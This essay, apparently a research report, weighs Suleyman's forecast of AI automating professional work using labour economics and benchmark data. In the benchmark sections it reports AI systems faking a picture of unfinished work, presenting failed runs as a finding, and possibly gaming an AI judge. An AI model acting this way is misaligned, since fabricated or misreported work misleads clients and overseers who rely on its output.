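Another remark at the conference is hard to reconcile with what he had told Patel in June, that people would do judgement and creative work once AI had taken over the drudgery. In December he said that AI systems were going to be "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste". He did not say when, at least in Lichtenberg's account. If he is right, AI will also learn to do well the work he had set aside for people. People might still do it because clients prefer a human being or because the law requires one, but he did not make that argument to Patel.

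He discussed AI's economic effects the same day with Ellie Austin, who hosts the Fortune Daily show. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI chief doesn’t believe in trickle-down economics*, he expected the gains from AI to spread faster than anything in history, with a "painful adaptation" along the way. The week before, he had told Axios that inequality would get worse for five to 10 years (until some time between 2031 and 2036) before the gains spread. He had also said that the average person would be "living as a Western millionaire in a decade". Both predictions could just about hold if the gains arrive late and all at once.

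Neither the "painful adaptation" nor the rise in inequality is a forecast of unemployment. Inequality could grow even if everyone had a job, if the owners of AI companies got richer much faster than wages rose. Still, this picture is harsher than the one he gave in June, when the main downside for workers was that they might end up busier. It is closer to what he had told Mogilko a year earlier.

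His example of how the gains would spread also matters for the professions in his forecast. He told Austin that people used to pay hundreds of dollars an hour for legal advice, health advice or comments on a business plan, and he offered the chatbot as the alternative. Advising clients, which is not a rote task, is part of the work that the February forecast seemed to leave to the imaginary lawyer. She loses nothing when a chatbot advises people who could never have afforded her, but some of the people it advises would otherwise have been her clients.

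He expects this access to spread quickly because AI will be cheap, and he compared it with the mobile phone. But according to Microsoft's own figures, which Lichtenberg cites, 28.8 percent of people in the richer countries of the Global North used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 16.2 percent in the Global South, and the gap was still widening.

In the December statements, Suleyman therefore pushed back the date for AI's abilities by between a few months and a year and a half, and narrowed the range of tasks a little. He also returned to some of the gloom about the transition that was largely missing in June. He gave no new date for the claim that drew most of the attention, that AI would "fully" automate most of this work, so August 2027 remains the deadline for judging it.

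## Can a job survive when most of its tasks are automated?

A job can survive when machines take over most of its tasks, and employers may even hire more people to do it. This happens when the service gets much cheaper and customers buy far more of it as a result. If they don't, most of the workers can lose their jobs even though the occupation still exists. Suleyman was right to tell Patel that automating tasks does not necessarily eliminate a role, but he made this sound more reassuring than labour economics suggests.

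### The task model

Much of the "taxonomy" that Suleyman credited to labour economists comes from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), a study of how computers had changed American jobs. The three economists split jobs such as bookkeeping into tasks and asked which tasks a computer could do, rather than whether it could replace the bookkeeper.

The economists called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Adding up a column of figures is one example. People often do the other tasks, which they called "nonroutine", without being able to explain how they do them so well. The economists quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque, and in offices, solving new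 problems and making persuasive arguments.

Their model of production fits on one line:

Output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work matters. The plus sign means a computer can replace a routine worker, so routine work pays less as computers get cheaper. The multiplication sign means firms need both kinds of work, so cheap computing makes nonroutine workers more productive. If β is one half and a firm quadruples its routine input, an extra hour of nonroutine work adds twice as much output as before. One of the paper's examples is legal research, which improves when a computer can search the literature thoroughly.

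Autor and colleagues tested the model on data about tasks in American jobs from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, work shifted from routine to nonroutine tasks, mostly in industries that were computerising quickly. They estimated that the model explained 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. This supports Suleyman's basic point, because it shows that a job can lose many of its old tasks and carry on.

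However, the line between routine and nonroutine work no longer marks the limit of what machines can do. Today's AI models learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. James Manyika, who runs Google's research and labs operations, says in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* that San Francisco has had driverless cars for three years. Suleyman expects AI to do much of the office work that the 2003 paper treated as safe. The paper's model still explains why human work can gain value when machines do the work around it, but it no longer identifies which human work will.

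*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three effects of technology on the demand for workers. Displacement occurs when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The productivity effect occurs when automation makes goods and services cheaper to produce, and the resulting growth in demand can create work in the tasks that people still do. Reinstatement occurs because new technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

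The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. An AI that checks contracts at 95 percent of a lawyer's cost displaces as much of her work as one that does it at 5 percent. But the more expensive AI hardly lowers the price of legal services, so it brings in few new clients.

New tasks have mattered in the past. Manyika cites research by Autor and others showing that more than 60 percent of today's jobs did not exist in 1945. Research summarised in MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* found that new kinds of work pay more because they require expertise that few people have yet. But the displaced lawyer may not get the new job, and AI may be able to do it too, a possibility Suleyman raised in *The Coming Wave*.

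### How many people the job needs

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If legal work gets 1 percent cheaper and clients buy 1.5 percent more of it, the elasticity is 1.5.

Suppose that a service has a price of 1, all of which pays for labour. AI then takes over a share *a* of the labour and costs *c* for each unit of the service. The remaining human work costs 1 − *a*, so the new price is (1 − *a*) + *c*. With an elasticity of *e*, customers buy ((1 − *a*) + *c*)^(−*e*) times as much as before. Multiplying that by the human work in each unit gives the total hours that people work, relative to before:

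Hours = (1 − *a*) × ((1 − *a*) + *c*)^(−*e*)

The table shows the results if AI costs 5 percent of the old price (*c* = 0.05).

| Share of labour automated | New price | Quantity bought, *e* = 1.5 | Human hours, *e* = 1.5 | Quantity bought, *e* = 0.5 | Human hours, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.45 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 17.2 | 1.72 | 2.58 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 68 | 0.68 | 4.08 | 0.04 |

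Automating 90 percent of the labour increases the work for people by 72 percent when demand is elastic (*e* = 1.5), but cuts it by about three-quarters when demand is inelastic (*e* = 0.5).

Even in the elastic case, the job grows and then shrinks. Human hours peak when AI does 90 percent of the work and fall below their original level once it does more than about 98 percent. As AI's share rises from 90 to 99 percent, the human work in each unit drops by nine-tenths, but the price drops by only six-tenths because customers still pay for the AI. Demand therefore grows too little to offset the lost human work. If AI cost 20 percent of the old price instead of 5, human hours would never rise above their original level, even with an elasticity of 1.5.

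The imaginary lawyer spends 31 of her 45 hours on the four tasks that Suleyman's February forecast could cover, so *a* is about 0.69. If the elasticity is 1.5, her profession would have 43 percent more work for people, and a firm of eight lawyers that kept its share of the market would need between 11 and 12. If the elasticity is 0.5, the firm would need about four, but Suleyman's forecast about tasks would be equally correct in both cases.

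The growth in the elastic case is an example of the Jevons paradox, with human labour as the resource. In the paradox, using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it, because demand grows by more than the saving. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons made the argument about coal, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has applied it to AI and office work.

The calculation assumes that competition forces firms to pass on all their savings to customers. If the eight lawyers don't lower their fees, they will make more money but attract no new clients. It also assumes that hourly pay and the quality of the service stay the same, and that the AI costs the same whether it does half the work or nearly all of it.

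The most doubtful assumption is that the elasticity stays constant while the price falls by 94 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) very roughly estimates how elasticity changed in three American industries. It fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

Bessen explains the decline by the uses people have for a product. Someone who owns hardly any clothes will pay a lot for the first set. As cloth gets cheaper, she buys more clothes and then curtains, but eventually she has enough, and further price cuts make little difference to how much she buys. In Bessen's simplest model, which doesn't count the cost of the machine separately, a 1 percent rise in productivity changes employment by *e* − 1 percent. Employment in an industry can therefore rise for decades and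 then fall, even if technology improves at a steady rate.

American cotton workers became nearly 30 times as productive during the nineteenth century, but people consumed 100 times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more workers. Mills weaving broad cloth from cotton and synthetic fibres employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 in 2011. Imports took some of those jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

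Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for the four occupations in Suleyman's forecast at prices far below today's, and it probably differs between them. Many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, so cheaper legal advice could find a large market. But a company that must publish audited accounts once a year won't order a second audit just because the price has halved. Manyika similarly thinks that there is still an enormous amount of software to build, but that the economy needs only so much of some other activities.

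### When the remaining tasks gain value

Demand determines how many hours people work in total, but the value of each hour also depends on how the tasks in a job fit together. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described an extreme case, in which the quality of a product is the quality of each step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin an otherwise excellent product. He named his model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

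Suppose the imaginary lawyer does each of her six tasks well enough 90 percent of the time, and a case succeeds only if all six go well. Her cases then succeed 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). If AI takes over four of the tasks and gets each right 99 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 78 percent. An improvement in her negotiating then adds 46 percent more to the chance of success than before, because the other tasks are less likely to go wrong.

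Autor applied the idea to automation in a 2015 article quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). He argued that when machines make some steps in a process cheaper, faster or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives everyday examples of work in which every part has to go right, such as drumming, where the player has to stay on the beat the whole time.

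*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's limited time to the model. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend the time on the others and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. In their model, partial automation can raise workers' income, and the usual measures of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks it could do, overstate how many workers it would displace.

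Manyika makes a related argument from his earlier work at McKinsey, which found that machines could automate about half of all tasks but only about 10 percent of occupations in full. He says the share of tasks has since risen a lot, but that fewer than 10 percent of occupations have at least 90 percent of their tasks open to automation. He says this is partly because many tasks depend on each other, so the slowest one limits how fast the work gets done. Manyika is a senior executive at a company that sells AI, and like Suleyman he has reason to reassure people. His figure also covers only occupations that AI could take over almost completely, so it does not show how many lawyers a firm would still need if AI did 69 percent of their work.

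The O-ring argument holds only if the AI does its tasks well. If it gets each of the four tasks right 80 percent of the time, any improvement in the lawyer's negotiating is worth 38 percent less than before AI, because the case is more likely to fail for some other reason. She may also have to check the AI's work, which takes up hours she was supposed to spend on clients.

Customers also have to want the extra attention. Some of the lawyer's clients will pay for 20 more hours of careful negotiation, while others were satisfied with the old service and would prefer a smaller bill. If most choose the smaller bill, the number of lawyers again depends on how many new clients the lower price attracts.

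Firms may also automate in sudden steps. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes how much a firm gains by automating the next, so a firm may adopt several tools together even if the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by looking at which tasks are adjacent in a workflow. An accounting firm that barely uses AI one year could therefore automate a series of tasks the next. Slow adoption so far is only weak evidence that Suleyman's deadline is wrong.

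### When they lose it

Automation can leave workers with tasks that almost anyone could do. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) compared school crossing guards, whose median pay was $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earned $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but far fewer people can do the controller's job.

Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the harder or the easier parts of a job. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is mostly solving problems and handling exceptions. Fewer people can do that, so pay rises and the number of clerks falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment grows but pay falls. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks would score about the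 same on measures of exposure to AI, but Autor and Thompson (2026) predict opposite changes in pay and employment for the two jobs.

The historical data fit this account. Autor and Thompson document in *Expertise* that, over about four decades, automation raised wages and reduced employment in occupations where it removed the less expert tasks. It lowered wages and increased employment where it removed the more expert ones.

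This complicates Suleyman's reassurance in June that a role need not go away. If AI takes over only the menial tasks, lawyers and accountants are in the position of the accounting clerks, and the historical pattern suggests fewer jobs with better pay. If AI also takes over much of the expert work, as his broader February forecast implies, more people would probably do the remaining work for less money. The role could survive in either case, but a lawyer may lose her job in the first and may have to take a pay cut in the second.

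If clients buy enough extra legal work, a firm may still need more experts, even though fewer people qualify. But the experts' pay would then rise, which would limit how far the price of that work could fall.

Automating the easy tasks of junior staff also removes their training. A trainee who checks hundreds of contracts learns which clauses cause trouble, and can use that knowledge in a negotiation ten years later. If software checks the contracts, the firm saves her salary now but may run short of experienced negotiators later. It could train her on old cases, as airlines train pilots in simulators, but it would have to pay for practice that clients used to pay for, and a rival could then hire her away. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, observes that employers are reluctant to invest in training when workers may leave and the technology keeps changing. Economists disagree about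 whether AI has reduced the hiring of young workers.

Firms can also redesign jobs around the remaining tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital might combine consulting other doctors and supervising the AI in one broad job, or hire a specialist for each. A radiologist who was paid well for reading images could find that neither arrangement requires that skill.

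People who keep their jobs may stay well paid for a long time. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a job as staying with a human until AI can do all of its core tasks. Near full automation in this model, the number of these jobs and workers' total income shrink at the same rate, so average pay in the remaining jobs need not collapse. High pay among the remaining lawyers would therefore not show that the profession was safe.

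Pay can also rise with automation and then fall abruptly. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a simulated economy with plenty of machines, in which wages climb until automation covers about 80 percent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 percent. Workers are scarce at first, and each new machine makes them more valuable, but past the threshold too many workers compete for the few tasks left. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions.

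### What happened to bank tellers

Economists often use the bank teller to show that automation need not destroy a job. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. Dispensing cash and taking deposits, which the machines could do, were among a teller's most common tasks. But the number of tellers did not fall as the machines spread.

According to Bessen, the average urban bank branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. The drop made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. The remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial products, which Bessen says made that part of the job more valuable.

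Bessen's figures suggest that the number of teller jobs held roughly steady. For every 100 branches with 20 tellers each, there were later 143 with 13 each, which is 7 percent fewer tellers in total. Vanguard's chief economist, who compares the case with AI in Fortune (2026), describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. The University of Michigan's Ford School reports a rise from just under 300,000 tellers in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, but most ATMs were installed long after 1970.

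Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, but Bessen also cites deregulation in remarks quoted in Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. Some of the growth in demand that saved tellers' jobs might therefore have happened without cash machines. A profession facing AI can't count on a similar change in the law.

Teller employment declined later. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that it has fallen nearly 30 percent since 2010, and that job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The bureau attributes the decline mainly to online banking, which has reduced both branch visits and the number of branches. It also expects improved cash machines and video kiosks to reduce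 the number of tellers in each branch.

Cash machines took over some branch work and made branches cheaper to run, whereas online banking gave customers a reason not to visit them. Tellers' skill with people was worth little to customers who no longer came in. Their pay does not suggest that this skill ever became very scarce, since the median teller earned $43,030 in 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers.

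AI could affect lawyers in both ways. Software that drafts and checks contracts inside a law firm is like the cash machine, because it makes the firm cheaper to run and may bring in clients. The chatbot that Suleyman recommended in December to people who used to pay for legal advice is more like online banking. But it might also show people that they have a case and send them to a lawyer, so its overall effect on legal jobs is uncertain. The number of tasks that AI can do inside a firm doesn't measure how many clients the firm will lose.

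### What follows from "tasks, not jobs"

Even if AI met Suleyman's February forecast in full, demand for lawyers could grow enough to keep most of them in work, but the forecast doesn't guarantee that. "Most, if not all" covers any share from just over half of the tasks to all of them, and the outcome depends on the share. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, human hours are 72 percent higher at 90 percent automation but 32 percent lower at 99 percent. If AI did every task, no work would be left for people at any elasticity.

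The survival of the role is also a very low standard. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance he could attribute largely to automation. But many of the occupations that survived had lost most of their jobs, as had happened in the textile mills. Suleyman is probably right that a role will not necessarily go away, but an accountant wants to know how many accountants there will be and what they will earn.

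Suleyman's timetable makes it less likely that demand will grow fast enough to protect jobs. Bessen argues that faster technical change creates jobs faster if demand is elastic enough and people still do part of the work. But his evidence comes from industries that found new customers over decades, and Suleyman gave law and accounting firms 12 to 18 months. At 90 percent automation, the elastic example depends on clients buying 17 times as much of the service. People who have never hired a lawyer would have to learn that they could afford one, and courts would have to handle the extra cases. Firms can stop hiring long before demand grows that much, so many people could lose work in the first few years even in a profession that eventually grew.

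## How much professional work can AI do now?

In early December 2026, about ten months after Suleyman's forecast, the best AI model could finish four in ten projects in a test built from paid freelance work. On tasks from a real research office, no model met the employer's standard. AI may well be able to do most self-contained digital tasks by August 2027, but it is not on course to do most of the work of lawyers and accountants without people correcting it.

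### What would count as "fully automated"

A task is fully automated when AI produces work that a client would accept and nobody has to correct. A success rate can therefore make AI seem closer to full automation than it is. Suppose AI drafts all the contracts that take the imaginary lawyer 12 hours a week, and 41 percent of them are fit to send. She doesn't know which ones, so she has to read them all. If reading a contract takes a fifth as long as writing it, she spends 2.4 hours reading and about 7 hours redoing the failures, so AI saves her about 2.5 hours. At a success rate of 95 percent, she would still spend 3 hours, about three-quarters of it reading contracts that turn out to be fine. She would have to keep reading them until she trusted the software enough to send its work unread.

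### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to this standard. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance jobs. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, according to the *Remote Labor Index* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the whole project. Human judges then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

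The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how three models handled client projects such as making a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, or a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company using the client's voiceover. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made a much better ring than earlier models did, but the prongs still looked unprofessional. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and used an image generator to fake the picture that was supposed to show it.

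*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent successfully completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index came out. The later scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety, except the last four, which come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
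| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model finished more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1. A sceptic looking at these scores would have thought Suleyman's forecast absurd in February but been much less sure by November.

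Microsoft's own models look weaker by this comparison. In June, Suleyman told Decoder that his team's new MAI-Thinking-1 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 on benchmarks, though Microsoft had not yet put it into production at scale. Opus 4.6 had completed only 10 of the 240 freelance projects, although Suleyman was talking mainly about coding.

The index is also a weak guide to the four occupations in the forecast. Its listed fields include design, architecture, audio, video, software and data analysis, but not law or accounting. The average project took a professional 25 hours and was worth about $580, or $23 an hour. Commercial lawyers charge many times that rate, and their clients may be harder to satisfy.

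### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, the nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written like this:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

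Here *t* is the time the task takes the expert, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", *h*, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

Time horizons on METR's original software tasks doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. At that rate, they would grow about 23-fold in the 18 months that Suleyman allowed. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that public models were still improving rapidly but their abilities were getting harder to measure.

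But a horizon describes tasks on which the model fails half the time. If a model's horizon were 45 hours, the imaginary lawyer's whole week, and *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 11 hours, but 95 percent of the time only on tasks shorter than about two hours and 20 minutes. The last figure would matter far more to a firm that wanted to stop checking the model's work.

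The growth rate of time horizons also needs careful interpretation, because some of the early progress was easier than it looked. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past the 30-minute level.

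The pattern doesn't hold outside software, which is a bigger problem for Suleyman's forecast. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the freelance projects that took people longer. The models couldn't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. A long horizon in software therefore does not mean that AI can do a lawyer's long tasks, or even all her 20-minute ones.

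Software work inside a company is also messier than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI on their own staff's work. Naam extrapolates from benchmarks to a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September at an 80 percent success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real tasks and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

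Those ratios compare the best models anywhere with two companies' internal results. When Naam uses the benchmark estimate for each company's own model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Naam also lists the objection that staff may ask for things nobody could do, which would count against the model. But these adjustments would have to be enormous to close the gap.

### Work in a real office

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It marked the results against the requirements it sets for staff. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

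The models often made mistakes of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

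*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Yet Fable 5.2 is the model that finished 99 freelance projects. The difference is probably that a freelance brief contains most of what the freelancer needs to know, whereas an employee has to find out what colleagues want and notice when a result makes no sense. Lawyers and accountants do both kinds of work, but a client who has used the same accountant for ten years is paying partly for the accountant's knowledge of the client's business.

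ORGWorld, a newer test, is more favourable to the forecast because it covers whole days. It puts AI agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent, so a firm's results would depend heavily on which model it used.

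AI has also become much better at operating office software, which it must do to replace someone "sitting down at a computer". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3 percent on part of a later version of the test.

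### Law, accounting and finance

Few tests show whether AI can complete legal or accounting work to a client's standard. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law and finance. SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 specialist data suppliers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall. With about 19 tasks per field on average, the test can cover only a small part of what lawyers do. The ranking also only compares models with each other, so first place doesn't show that a partner at a firm would approve the model's work.

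OpenAI's GDPval covers more of the economy. Kan and colleagues criticise it for choosing fields by their share of GDP. They think a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where the best models matter most, because AI's effects are very uneven. Broad coverage is an advantage for assessing Suleyman's forecast, though, because he was talking about ordinary professional work.

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expected higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate an entire profession. An accountant's clients, for example, rarely provide complete records and a clear question.

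AutomationBench tests routine business workflows, which are closer to the administrative part of these jobs. Anthropic reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scores 53.9 percent on the test and Fable 5.2 scores 51.4, up from 31.4 for Fable 5.1. The company also says Fable 5.2 can build financial reports that might otherwise take a week. That would save an analyst a lot of time, even if she spent a day checking the report.

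### Does progress in coding carry over to law?

Developers have improved AI's programming partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In programming, a computer can supply the reward by running the code. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Legal drafting often has both problems, because two good lawyers may prefer different wording and a bad clause may do no harm until a dispute years later.

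For this reason, Patel argued on Decoder that coding is a poor guide to law. Suleyman replied that programming needs judgement too, which has some force, since running code doesn't show whether it will be easy to extend. But he conceded that code is "still primarily a verifiable reward signal". His better argument was that AI had become good at conversation through feedback from real use.

User feedback works best when users can recognise a good answer. Someone can judge a chatbot's restaurant recommendation after one meal, but may never know whether the shareholders' agreement it drafted is any good, and may rate a confident mistake highly. Experienced lawyers could mark the answers instead, but that is slower and more expensive than testing code by running it.

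Developers might try to replace the lawyers with an AI judge. The Center for AI Safety built one for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models agreed with those of human judges. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent. For Opus 4.8, it passed 18.8 percent and human judges passed 8.33 percent. The AI judge could not operate professional software well enough to inspect the work, so it was likely to miss things like the faked bathroom. A model trained to get high marks from such a judge could get better at passing without doing better work. In law, for example, it might produce memos full of real cases that don't support their arguments.

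Yet the same index provides the strongest evidence on Suleyman's side. The best score on projects such as animations and bathroom designs rose from 2.5 percent to Anthropic's 41.3 percent in about 13 months, even though no computer can mark such work right or wrong.

In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's latest results show a similar gap. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

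It is less clear that the gap is growing. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below" it. This improvement is difficult to compare with a time horizon that doubles every few months. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Coding is also less automated than the contrast with law can make it sound. FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes. Fable 5.2 has the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1 percent. So even in the field that Suleyman used as his model for other professions, the best AI meets this strict standard about half the time.

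Accounting probably lies between the two. Software can check that the books balance and that each payment has an invoice, but it can't confirm that a company's estimate of its bad debts is reasonable. If automatic checking matters as much as Patel thinks, bookkeeping should be fully automated well before auditing, and contract negotiation should come last.

### From a capable model to automated work

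A model can pass a test without making anyone more productive. For example, METR found in 2025 that AI slowed experienced software developers down, though that finding is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes later attempts to measure AI's effect on productivity, including one that estimates time savings from coding agents' transcripts.

By November, METR was examining whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America reports that AI may have doubled the pace of progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR described considerable uncertainty about how to interpret it. The pace of a company's research is also a different measure from the time one developer takes to complete a task. Still, the earlier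 finding of a slowdown is no longer a good reason to doubt Suleyman's forecast. A better reason is that few accounting firms will reorganise their work around AI as quickly as Anthropic, whose engineers build these models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that changes in people and organisations will limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. Epoch's simpler explanation for slow effects is that work meeting 65 percent of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the rest. Hong and colleagues expect employers to hand over each task once AI can do it to a human standard. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

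The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If quality is the obstacle, offices could automate a lot of work soon after a good enough model appears. If organisations are the obstacle, the same model could go unused while firms settle questions of liability and retrain their staff. Epoch's charts support the first explanation, but Epoch is a small group of AI specialists and a wrong chart does it little harm, whereas a law firm that misses a filing date may face a claim from its client.

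Cost can also be an obstacle. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each freelance project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, each acceptable result could cost as much as $950, while the average project was worth about $580. With the same spending limit, a success rate of 41.3 percent would lower the maximum to about $360, not including the cost of paying someone to identify the acceptable results. Kan and colleagues write that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2, even though Anthropic charges a fifth less for it than for Fable 5.1.

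### Which parts of the forecast are on course?

Suleyman's claim about ability is partly on course, since AI could plausibly complete most self-contained digital projects by August 2027. Another improvement as large as the one between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 would raise the Remote Labor Index score to about 65 percent. His December claim, which covered "many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks", fits the evidence better than his February one.

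"Most, if not all, professional tasks" is still too strong a claim. It includes work that Epoch and METR found models did badly, such as deciding which question to ask or noticing that a result can't be right. Models are improving at these skills, but no measurement shows them reaching a professional standard by next summer.

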